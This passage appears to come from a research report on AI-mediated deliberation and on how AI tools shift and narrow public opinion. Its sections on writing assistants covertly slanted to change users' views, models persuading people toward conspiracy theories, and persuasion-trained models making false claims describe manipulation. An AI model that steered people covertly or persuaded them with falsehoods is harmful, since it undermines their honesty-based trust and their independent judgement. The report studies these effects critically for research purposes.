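A facilitator can also look for arguments that a group hasn't heard. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues compared this approach with consensus-seeking in discussions of two Dutch climate policies (compulsory home energy improvements and more offshore wind power). Their "supportive" AI summarised the discussion, identified common ground and suggested compromises. Their "deliberative" AI used a survey of more than 12,000 people to identify which kind of person was missing from the conversation, described that person to the group, and presented evidence for that person's objections.

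Four groups of four people each had one 15-minute discussion with each AI, on different policies. With the consensus-seeking AI, two of the groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. With the other AI, most groups became more moderate, and participants rated it higher for bringing in new arguments (5.17 versus 3.98). The persuasive-arguments theory of group polarization predicts this pattern, since a summary of a one-sided discussion repeats the same one-sided reasons.

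The experiment involved 16 master's students, far too few to settle the matter, and Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive. It included no discussion without AI for comparison, so we can't tell whether the consensus-seeking AI increased polarization or merely failed to prevent it. Becoming more moderate is also not always an improvement. An AI that always argues for the side missing from the discussion will tend to pull a group back from its initial view, even when that view was well founded.

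### Lost minorities and agreeable abstractions

The Habermas Machine gave minorities at least their proportional weight, but it worked with groups of about five and used models trained for the task. Summaries of many more opinions may be less fair. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had language models summarise 1,000 opinions at a time on two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. Every model was worse at representing people who considered their own view a minority view.

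Some of this gap may be unavoidable, because a short summary can't give a rare opinion as much space as a common one. But the gap still matters to anyone who treats later agreement as a sign of reflection. If a summary omits an objection from the few people who have used a service, other readers can't weigh that objection, however carefully they think.

For large groups, Tessler and colleagues propose working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, each with its own statement. The mediator would then look for agreement among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every stage, which would make the process easier to check than one summary of a thousand opinions. But the mediator could repeat the same error at many tables. Suppose one resident at each table uses a wheelchair and objects to a new street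 layout. If the mediator tends to drop objections that only one person raises, it could drop this one at all 100 tables, and the statements passed to the next stage would not show that 100 people had made it.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes tools for finding such losses but reports no trial of them. One tool scores how closely a statement matches each important critique, with a low score suggesting an omission. Another removes a person's contribution and generates the statement again to see which clauses change. In the session on compulsory voting, this could help confirm that the proposal to fund turnout measures didn't depend on any participant's contribution. However, if two people made the same point, removing either one's contribution might change nothing.

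Vagueness is a different problem, because a statement can include everyone without committing them to anything. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), on work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, notes that people on different sides agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on specific ones. "Everyone deserves to live in safety" might win almost unanimous support, while a proposal about who should control a particular checkpoint would not. The researchers suggest measuring how concrete statements are and selecting for concreteness as well as agreement. They also want participants to vote on any statement an AI writes, although people who accept the same wording may still understand it differently.

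### An AI that only asks questions

An AI reflection aid avoids several of these problems because it writes no group statement and leaves people to talk to one another. In the October 2026 trial by Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind and MIT, 1,173 Americans discussed one of three policies in 391 groups of three. The policies were ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, and letting police use live facial recognition in public. Everyone first read a neutral briefing. For the next seven minutes, some people talked to a reflection chatbot, others wrote answers to similar questions on their own, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

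The researchers scored the discussions on qualities such as how well people justified their views and how respectfully they treated counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control groups, which means about 62% of them scored above the median control group. Groups whose members had reflected alone did no better than the control groups and scored 0.27 standard deviations lower than the chatbot groups. The chatbot's benefit appeared only in groups whose members had started on opposite sides.

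The same language model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so it might have given higher scores to habits of expression that people picked up from talking to it. The researchers found good agreement between its scores, those of a second model, and human judgements of 108 messages, which makes this less of a worry. Better discussion also doesn't guarantee better conclusions, because someone can justify a view politely and at length without getting any closer to what they would think after full consideration.

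Before the discussion, 30.1% of chatbot users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% of those who reflected alone and 17.4% of the control group, who watched an unrelated video. More than half of the changes among chatbot users might therefore have happened without any reflection. During the discussion, the control group's ratings changed more. By the end, the average size of the change from the initial rating was almost the same in all three conditions: 0.73 points on a seven-point scale with the chatbot, 0.76 with solitary reflection and 0.79 in the control group.

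Li and colleagues infer from these totals that the chatbot didn't systematically steer people. But people can change by the same amount in both conditions and still change in different directions. Suppose Ana starts at 5 and Ben at 3. After the video and discussion, both would end at 4. After talking instead to a chatbot that flatters whatever view a user expresses, Ana would end at 6 and Ben at 2. Each would move one point in either condition, but the chatbot would reverse the direction of both changes.

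The researchers also found that the average direction of change didn't differ between conditions. This is better evidence, because it makes it less likely that the chatbot pushed everyone towards the same side of a policy. But the average would not reveal the flattering chatbot, since Ana's and Ben's changes cancel out. It also includes changes made during the discussion, when the group might have undone some earlier steering. A more sensitive test would group people by their starting views and compare which way they had moved by the time the discussion began. Randomly assigning people to chatbots that asked different questions would be better still.

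Opinions converged most during the discussion in groups that had used the chatbot. In those groups, the gap between the two members who disagreed most shrank by 0.56 points, compared with 0.45 after solitary reflection and 0.37 in the control group. Li and colleagues suggest that AI reflection may prepare people to build deeper consensus, but they report no test of whether these figures differ. Judging by the uncertainty of the control group's figure, the 0.19-point difference between the chatbot and control groups could easily be due to chance.

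They also measured convergence only from the end of the reflection stage, so the chatbot groups could have converged more during the discussion and still ended further apart than the control groups. Suppose the average gap started at 3 points in both conditions, and the chatbot widened it to 3.3 during reflection by helping people see what they disagreed about. After the discussion, the gap would be 2.74 in the chatbot groups and 2.63 in the control groups.

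## How AI tools shift and narrow what people think and write

Trials of mediators assess one group at a time, so they can't show what happens when thousands of groups, and the people in them, rely on similar AI systems. In the jury calculation, when 101 voters each followed the same adviser half the time, the majority's accuracy fell from 98% to 80%. AI tools could do something similar to public opinion, but only if three things are true, each with weaker evidence than the one before: different companies' tools lean the same way, people move towards what their tool suggests, and these shifts leave the population with a narrower range of views.

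### How alike different models are

The best-known measurements are from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared time to a river.

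These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to the same request would normally be. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8, because they dealt with the same subject in a similar style. Pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. But time was one of the least varied of 12 metaphor topics the researchers tried, and changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse.

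They also pointed out that Jiang and colleagues had not compared the models with people. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, testing 23 models in 13 languages on 390 prompts that several people had already answered.

| Who wrote the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.657 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
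| The same model twice | 0.857 |

Someone who switches to a second model therefore gets more variety than someone who asks the first model again, but less than someone who asks another person. Models were more alike than people in every language except Basque. The models' answers were about four times as long as people's, which could affect the scores. Davey and colleagues showed that length didn't explain why a single model repeated itself, but they reported no such check for pairs of different models.

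Different models also often make the same mistakes. In Kim, Garg and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer would attract people too.

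Asking a model from a different family is a common precaution, but it helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families, both would accept 9.8%. With 0.26, the average across families, both would accept 8.2%. If the second model came from the same family but accepted only 10% of false claims, both would accept 6.3%. Choosing a more accurate second model can therefore reduce shared errors more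 than choosing one from a different family. In the actual data, pairing models from different families reduced shared false acceptances from 9.8% to 8.9% under one method of reading the models' internal activity, and raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% under another.

Most of these results concern style or facts, but some evidence concerns values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the choices of ten models, including Chinese ones, in 3,000 everyday dilemmas. The values behind their choices correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models, while the 47 human participants varied considerably. The models' profile also closely matched the overall human one. If this is right, the models offer everyone something close to the average person's priorities, and someone with unusual values won't find them better represented by switching models. However, the correlations appear to compare profiles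 of ten broad values, so they could hide disagreements over particular dilemmas.

Results from political tests are less uniform. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reviews one study in which models agreed with left-wing parties more than 75% of the time on a voting-advice quiz for Germany's 2025 election. Other studies found that Chinese models favour centralised government and Western models favour liberal-democratic values. A model's answers can also change with the language of the question. Two models that score alike on one questionnaire may therefore favour different answers to a question that a citizens' assembly has to decide.

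### What AI agents lose when they deliberate

Similar starting points matter especially when AI agents discuss an issue among themselves, as they do on behalf of users on Habermolt. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tracked what happens to information in such discussions. They broke 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 issues in the news into short factual statements and marked those that could change how someone judged the issue. Each agent received some of the facts and was assigned a yes or no position. After three rounds of discussion, the researchers checked which facts still appeared in any agent's statement.

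The agents' positions converged, and between 22% and 72% of the critical facts disappeared, depending on the model, the kind of issue and who could read whom. Discussion caused much of the loss. On news issues, agents running on GPT-4.1 lost 68% of the critical facts when they all read one another's statements, but only 19% when they wrote for the same number of rounds without seeing what the others wrote. The facts that survived were more abstract than those that disappeared. In a debate on compulsory voting, for example, "fines raised turnout where polling stations opened at weekends" might become "fines can raise turnout", which omits a condition that an opponent could need to make their case.

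A group can consider a fact and still leave it out of its final statement, since any summary has to omit something. Wan and colleagues therefore also tested uncontroversial dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly with all the facts. Groups of agents judged 19% of them wrongly. This suggests that some of the lost facts matter, although partial information and assigned positions also handicapped the agents. The researchers did not measure how many facts human groups lose, and people in discussions withhold information too.

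Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart, but almost as many facts disappeared. More facts survived when the group mixed models. On news issues, a group with models from three companies kept 60% of the critical facts, compared with 36% for a group of three OpenAI models. Diversity may explain little of that difference, because groups made up entirely of Gemini or Qwen, the other two companies' models, kept 65% and 72% when all the agents could read what the others wrote.

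In 59% to 76% of cases, the final majority position matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly. With only two possible answers, about half would match by chance, and the facts may have favoured one answer. The result is therefore only moderate evidence that agents drift back to their model's leaning.

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) found the opposite in 1,980 discussions among five AI agents on topics from citizens' assemblies. The agents moved slightly further apart, whereas people in such assemblies usually move closer together. The two results are compatible because the agents' starting points differed. Wan and colleagues assigned their agents opposing positions, which they could easily abandon. Flechtner's agents mostly gave their own views and began with about a third of the diversity of a human assembly, so they had little room to converge. A change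 in spread among AI agents may depend more on how the researchers set them up than on anything the agents learned from one another.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

People can also take on a tool's leaning without discussing the issue with it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues report the first large experiment on this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their text, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to argue that social media is either good or bad.

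People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

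Laziness explains part of the effect on the posts, since people who finished quickly followed the assistant more. But people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences still moved towards the assistant's view. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new arguments fully explain the effect, because the assistant's influence was about as strong in people's first sentences as in their last. They suggest that people may partly infer what they think from what they have just written.

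*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, tested this more directly in two experiments with 2,582 participants. In the first, everyone wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote with an AI assistant that favoured testing, and others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing on their own. The assistant shifted attitudes more than the list did. If the arguments alone had changed people's views, the list should have worked about as well, unless people read it less attentively.

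The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the researchers had measured participants' opinions weeks before it, a step missing from the 2023 experiment. Participants with an assistant moved towards its position, while those without one did not move. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

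In the first experiment, opinions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's on a five-point scale. Dolan reports that this held even for the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of its suggestions. Participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so this group is not directly comparable with the unaided writers. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none probably started further from its position than average, which makes their shift harder to dismiss.

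*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an influence can go unnoticed. People writing with AI tend to start by judging its suggestion instead of working out what they want to say, and they feel in control because they can edit anything. A participant who uses an assistant to write an opening opinion for a mediated discussion could therefore arrive already leaning toward the assistant's view. Mor Naaman, who worked on several of these experiments, says in Science News (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*) that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts.

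In all these experiments, the researchers made the assistant strongly one-sided. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of its complete sentences argued for the assigned position, far more than one would expect from an ordinary tool. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), which reviews research on whether gender bias passes from AI into people's writing, describes a German study that found no transfer, but the assistant in that study had no measurable bias to pass on. The experiments therefore show how people respond to a one-sided assistant, and the effect of everyday tools depends on how strongly they lean.

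### Persuasion towards truth and falsehood

In a conversation, an AI system can respond to a particular person's reasons, which makes genuine reconsideration more likely. The most encouraging example comes from *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then discussed it with an AI system over three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99% of a sample of the AI's claims as true. This lasting change in response to accurate evidence about their own reasons is close to what full consideration requires.

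The same method can also increase belief in conspiracies. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with an AI system that argued for or against it. A version without the usual safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version had similar effects. Participants rated the AI more favourably when it promoted the conspiracy.

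By Goldman's test, participants' agreement with the AI was poor evidence about the conspiracy theory, because the AI could move them towards the theory about as easily as away from it. Instructing the AI to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and a later corrective conversation undid the false beliefs. Participants responded to evidence, but they couldn't easily tell during the conversation whether it was sound.

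Conversational AI can also shift people's political views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training models to persuade, or prompting them to fill their messages with information, increased their persuasiveness more than tailoring arguments to the individual did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues found that AI systems could shift support for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland, mainly by offering factual claims and evidence. Some of the claims were false, and in all three countries models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims.

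A participant may leave a session with an AI adviser with a new opinion and five facts to support it. Someone has to check those facts to find out whether the participant was well informed or badly misled. This is even harder for value judgements, because an adviser can mislead with true statements by choosing which considerations to mention.

### Whether the range of views gets narrower

A shift towards a tool's position doesn't necessarily reduce the spread of opinion. Suppose three people rate a policy 1, 2 and 3 on a five-point scale, and an AI system favours a rating of 5. If each moves up by half a point, they end at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, as far apart as before. If each moves a quarter of the way to the AI's position, they end at 2, 2.75 and 3.5, and the range falls from 2 to 1.5. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found an average shift of half a point, which is compatible with either pattern.

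Tools that lean in different directions can push people apart, as the two assistants in the 2023 experiment did. A tool that flatters each user's existing opinion would also push people apart. What people think and write is most likely to narrow across a population if many of them use tools that lean the same way. The similarity between models makes this narrowing plausible, but researchers have to show it separately for what people write, what reasons they consider and what they value.

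There is good evidence that AI tools shift and narrow people's wording. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites several studies in which AI assistance made different authors' texts more alike. In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote another paragraph from each writer's rating, notes or text, and the writers could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time, and preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases.

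Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which were AI-assisted. The AI-assisted paragraphs made their writers seem more confident, more optimistic and less angry. These paragraphs were also more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers judged. The standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5 on a 100-point scale, mainly because hesitant writers now sounded sure of themselves.

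Yet the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions, so similar wording doesn't mean moderate or converging opinions. Participants in a deliberation who read one another's polished paragraphs could think the group is more certain and more extreme than it is, and respond to positions that nobody quite holds. Most writers said they didn't want AI to exaggerate their views, but warnings about this didn't make them edit more. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly help either. Röttger and colleagues reduced the unwanted distortions by training another model to select among drafts, but users liked the results less.

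There is less evidence that AI narrows the range of arguments people consider. Some of the studies cited in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* found that AI-assisted texts, including survey answers, varied less in content as well as in vocabulary. This matters to anyone who collects public comments to find reasons officials have missed. But a writer may think of an argument and leave it out because the AI's paragraph already seems good enough. To show that people consider fewer arguments, researchers would have to ask writers what else they had thought of.

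Most of the evidence that values are narrowing concerns the models rather than their users. The writing experiments measured attitudes to policies such as the death penalty, and a person's attitude to a policy can change while their values stay the same. Years of advice from systems with near-identical priorities might make people's priorities more alike, but these experiments lasted minutes and can't show whether that happens.

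Designers can also use AI to widen the range of views. In the small trial by Xia and colleagues, participants rated an AI higher for new arguments when it spoke for a missing viewpoint. In *More Is Not More* (2026), people who compared sets of AI-written opinions judged that giving the AI roles to play produced the broader range of viewpoints 38% of the time, compared with 29% for a basic prompt. The gain was modest, and when the AI characters discussed the issue with one another, they settled on shared ways of framing it. These methods also depend on people choosing to use them. Since most writers in the British study accepted what the AI gave them, default settings probably matter more than what a careful user could obtain.

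### Feedback between users and models

Companies train AI models partly on what people write, so text influenced by a model can become part of its later training data. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examines whether this feedback loop could entrench false beliefs across a population. In the paper's mathematical model, this lock-in results from the loop combined with people's excessive trust in the AI.

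A simple case shows how the two combine. Suppose the available evidence makes it three times as likely that fines raise turnout as that they don't, and everyone knows this. An AI system trained on people's opinions reports the same odds of 3 to 1. If people mistake the report for new evidence, they multiply the odds and reach 9 to 1. The next version of the AI is trained on these opinions and reports 9 to 1. If people make the same mistake again, they reach 81 to 1, or almost 99% certainty, without having learned anything new about fines. A contrary study as strong as the original evidence would have brought them back to even odds at the start, but now it would leave them at 27 to 1, still 96% sure.

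Unlike a cascade, which a little public evidence can break, this process makes people more confident with each round. It would not happen if people recognised that the AI was repeating their own opinions. How readily they notice such things in practice is uncertain, but an experiment on perception is not encouraging. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They switched to the AI's answer about 33% of the time when it disagreed with them, and changed their answer only 0.3% of the time when it agreed. Their own judgements also became more biased. However, people may be easier to influence on this task than on others, since few care much about being right about faces.

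To study real users, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* uses WildChat, a large collection of people's conversations with chatbots. The variety of concepts in the conversations fell around the release of new model versions, which the researchers describe as partial support for their hypothesis. A new version might have narrowed what users thought about, but it might also have attracted different users or encouraged existing ones to bring it different tasks, such as more programming. What people ask a chatbot about can also become less varied while their beliefs and values stay as diverse as before. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to follow the same people for years, measure their opinions and reasons away from the chatbot, and compare them with similar people who rarely use one.

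## Tests for convergence that should count as extrapolation

No single measurement can show why people came to agree. A smaller spread of opinion can result from any of the five routes to agreement, and one persuasive account of an issue can both reshuffle people's positions and make their reasons fit their preferences better. Treating an agreement as an extrapolation of people's values therefore requires several checks with different weaknesses.

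### What existing audits check

One approach judges an AI system by whether it changes people's opinions the way a deliberative poll would. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models, either about policies that earlier polls had covered or about travel. For each of 65 proposals, they compared the average change in opinion with the change in the poll. The policy conversations tended to move people in the same direction as the polls, while the travel conversations did not. However, unlike the polls, the policy conversations did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

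Hewitt and colleagues treat a resemblance between the changes a model produces and those a deliberative poll produces as provisional evidence that the model's influence is acceptable. They concede that a model could produce the same changes in a different way, and that a model that informed people better than the poll might score worse. The people who write a poll's briefing could also share a bias with the texts used to train a model.

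Flechtner sets three conditions for saying that a group of AI agents has deliberated: good discussion, a fit between reasons and preferences, and enough diversity at the start. A group must meet all three, but meeting them is evidence of deliberation, not proof. Diversity is required because agents that started with similar views can look as if they have reconciled different ones. Parisi and colleagues found that their facilitators shifted donations without raising agreement, and they want auditors to report separately on agreement, decisions, the conduct of the discussion, and participants' opinions of it.

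Other proposals concern what participants read. If 100,000 people submit arguments about a night-bus service, nobody can read them all, so a procedure has to choose a few for each voter. *Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) sets seven criteria for that procedure. It must always give the same result on the same data, score each argument using only a limited set of related ones, ignore who wrote what, and work without interpreting the text. Anyone must be able to reconstruct a past selection and dispute each part of it, and voters must control the settings. The paper gives a practical check for each criterion, such as swapping the authors' names to see whether the ranking changes.

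Syed and colleagues accept that the Habermas Machine can find more common ground than human mediators, but they would still bar it from binding decisions because nobody can reconstruct how it arrived at a statement. Their own rule meets all seven criteria. In their night-bus example, it shows voters two of the five supporting arguments, about stranded shift workers and drink-driving, and omits cost and emissions. Anyone can check why the rule selected those two, but voters could still converge without having considered the other arguments.

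Zaghouani proposes tracing each clause of a group statement to the contributions behind it. Participants could challenge three clauses per round, or more if their viewpoint was under-represented, and a fifth of the participants acting together could force the group to reconsider the text.

| Proposal | What auditors examine | Bad agreement that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and colleagues | Whether AI moves people as deliberative polls did | A bias that the polls and the AI share |
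| Flechtner | Discussion quality, fit between reasons and preferences, initial diversity | One slanted account that persuades a diverse group |
| Parisi and colleagues | Agreement, decisions, conduct and perceptions, each compared with groups without AI | Conformity that occurs with or without AI |
| Syed and colleagues | Whether anyone can recompute why a voter saw an argument | Agreement based on an incomplete set of arguments |
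| Zaghouani | Whose contributions a statement reflects | Conformity among people whom the statement represents fairly |

The seven tests below are meant to show whether an agreement is what people would value after more thought, which none of these audits was designed to do. The set is this report's own and nobody has tried it as a whole, but most of its parts come from earlier work, credited under each test. There is no accepted pass mark. Bächtiger and Lindell, in *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites*, noted that researchers had not set threshold values even for high and low deliberative quality. Organisers will have to choose their own margins and should publish them before seeing any results.

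### 1. Separate groups reach the same place

In one test, organisers randomly assign people from one population to isolated groups that all discuss the same question. Salganik, Dodds and Watts used this design for songs, and Macy and colleagues for political opinions. The organisers then compare the groups' average views. The agreement passes if the averages differ by little more than chance would produce, and fails if people's conclusions depend heavily on which group they were assigned to.

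Simple averaging can produce a false pass. Randomly assigned groups start with similar averages, so if everyone moves halfway towards their group's average, the groups stay close together even if nobody has considered a reason. To detect this, organisers can fill some groups mostly with supporters of fines for non-voters and others mostly with opponents, then compare similar people across groups. If people are only averaging, a mild supporter will end up much keener on fines in the first kind of group than in the second.

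Groups can also agree because of something they all share, such as a briefing or a mediator.

### 2. The result survives a change of mediator

In one test, organisers randomly assign groups to different mediators, including trained humans, and compare the groups' final views. These views should differ across mediators by less than a margin set in advance. The trial also needs enough groups to detect a larger difference, so a finding of "no significant difference" in a small trial isn't sufficient.

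A test for shared AI bias needs a human comparison, because comparing AI models only with each other can't reveal a bias they all share. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how their six models moved people on any of 12 topics, after correcting for multiple comparisons. The models might all have been fair, or they might all have leaned the same way. Parisi and colleagues left out human facilitators because nobody hires a professional for a five-minute meeting. That is reasonable for testing whether AI is better than no facilitator, but it leaves shared bias untested. Adding a human comparison need not be expensive. Zaghouani proposes a trial with human facilitators, an AI mediator alone and three versions of an AI mediator with added protections, and estimates that it would cost $11,000 to $15,000 for 750 participants.

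Human mediators can share a bias with AI, especially if they use AI to write their drafts. Another check is to instruct otherwise identical mediators to lean slightly for or against fines. If the groups' conclusions lean the same way as their mediators, participants are not filtering out a mediator's leaning, so their approval of even an apparently neutral mediator's draft is weak evidence of genuine convergence.

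When a leaning does appear, organisers can look for its source. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* found that the chatbot Grok had a pro-life bias in contextual claims it generated. Grok's guidelines were then removed one at a time, and without one particular guideline the bias was no longer statistically significant.

### Three cases with the same fall in spread

Suppose 40 groups of 20 people rate fines for non-voters from 0 to 10. In each of three cases, the variance within groups falls from 6 to 2. The between-group variance starts at 0.3, about what random assignment would produce (6/20). The between-group share is

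between-group variance / (between-group variance + within-group variance)

In case A, the between-group variance stays at 0.3. In case B, it rises to 3. In case C, half the groups have one mediator and half have another. The variance between groups with the same mediator is 0.3, but the two mediators' overall averages are 2 points apart. Each average is 1 point from the midpoint, so the variance across all the groups is 0.3 + 1² = 1.3.

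| | Within groups | Between groups | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 6 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Case A | 2 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| Case B | 2 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Case C, either mediator alone | 2 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| Case C, both mediators | 2 | 1.3 | 0.39 |

Someone observing only one group would see the same convergence in all three cases. In case A, the groups also agree with one another. The between-group share has risen slightly, but only because people within each group now differ less.

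In case B, the total variance has fallen only from 6.3 to 5. Most of the disagreement that was within groups is now between them, so a person's final view depends largely on which group they joined. Early speakers or a local majority may have decided the outcome.

An auditor who studied only one mediator could not tell case C from case A. With 20 groups per mediator, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.35 points, so the mediators almost certainly caused the 2-point difference. The figures don't show which mediator was fairer, or whether either was fair.

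Case A could still be the result of bias. Suppose people would give fines an average of 4 after full consideration, but the mediator moves everyone up by 2 points. Neither variance changes, so the between-group share is still 0.13. A group's final average is v + b + e, where v is the considered average, b is the mediator's bias and e is chance variation in that group. Comparing two groups with the same mediator cancels b. Comparing two mediators shows only the difference between their biases, which is zero if they have the same bias. To detect a shared bias, organisers have to change the reasons people hear.

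### 3. Views follow reasons

If people are responding to reasons, their views should change when the reasons change and stay much the same when only the number of supporters or the order of speakers changes. Organisers can test this by randomly varying whether groups see a running count of supporters, the order in which people speak, and whether a particular argument appears early, late or not at all. Macy and colleagues' hidden and visible party cues are a model for hiding or showing the count, and Goyal and colleagues' transcripts show how to link changes in people's views to what others said.

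Correcting a false claim is an even clearer test. Suppose the average rating of fines rises from 4 to 6 after people read that fines raise turnout by ten percentage points, and the figure later turns out to be wrong. People who gave the figure as their reason should move back towards 4, while those who cited a duty to vote need not. If everyone stays at 6, some may now hold the view because the rest of the group does. Others may have found better reasons since, so organisers should record everyone's reasons before announcing the correction.

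Organisers can test a moral reason by changing the case so that the reason no longer applies, even though moral reasons can't be wrong in the way that a turnout figure can. Someone who opposes fines because they burden the poor should object less to a fine that exempts people on low incomes.

Group decisions can depend more on rank than on reasons. In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups with a senior member made two business decisions, some with an AI system that argued against the emerging majority. The outcome matched the senior member's preference in 80% of cases across all conditions. Senior members may sometimes have had the better arguments, and randomly assigning seniority would help show how often.

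Two related measures are less conclusive. Zaghouani's method of removing a contribution and regenerating the statement shows whether that contribution influenced the mediator's text, but not whether it influenced the participants. The Deliberative Reason Index can rise because one person copied another's policy ranking, so a rise is not enough to pass this test.

An agreement can pass the test even when people have heard a lopsided selection of true arguments, because they may respond well to each argument they hear but never hear the others.

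### 4. The view holds in private, over time and under challenge

Participants rate the issue privately at the end of the discussion and again several months later. Before the second rating, a randomly chosen half of them read the best case against the group's view, written by people who disagree with that view and checked for accuracy. Deliberative polls already use private ratings and sometimes a delayed follow-up.

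Private ratings remove the incentive to please others in the room, but people may still answer strategically. In 2004, a citizens' assembly in British Columbia had to draft a referendum question on the electoral system. Niemeyer and colleagues report that members came under pressure near the end to join a consensus so that the assembly would have as much influence as possible on the vote. It is therefore better to repeat the private question once nothing depends on the answer.

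Opinions can change over several months without any discussion, so the follow-up needs a comparison group that never took part. Suppose discussion raised participants' average rating of fines from 4 to 6, and six months later it is 5.5. If the comparison group rose from 4 to 4.5 over the same period, only 1 point of the original 2-point rise can be credited to the discussion. Without the comparison group, participants would seem to have kept three-quarters of the change instead of half.

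The agreement fails the test if most people abandon it on hearing an objection that any balanced briefing would have contained, because that means the group had not considered the question fully. It can still pass if some people change their minds after hearing the counterargument, since people should take a good new objection into account.

People can also keep a view out of pride, or because they have spent the intervening months asking the same chatbot about it. Organisers should ask about both and compare people who used the chatbot often with people who rarely did.

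### 5. Participants accept the process and the change

Before the discussion, organisers explain who built the mediator, how it selects and words material, and how it has affected earlier groups, then ask whether participants accept being influenced in this way. This question draws on Yudkowsky's condition that extrapolation should proceed as people wish it to. After the discussion, organisers tell each participant what happened in their group and ask whether they still stand by any change of mind. This second question draws on Christman's idea that a value is not a person's own if they would reject it on learning how they acquired it.

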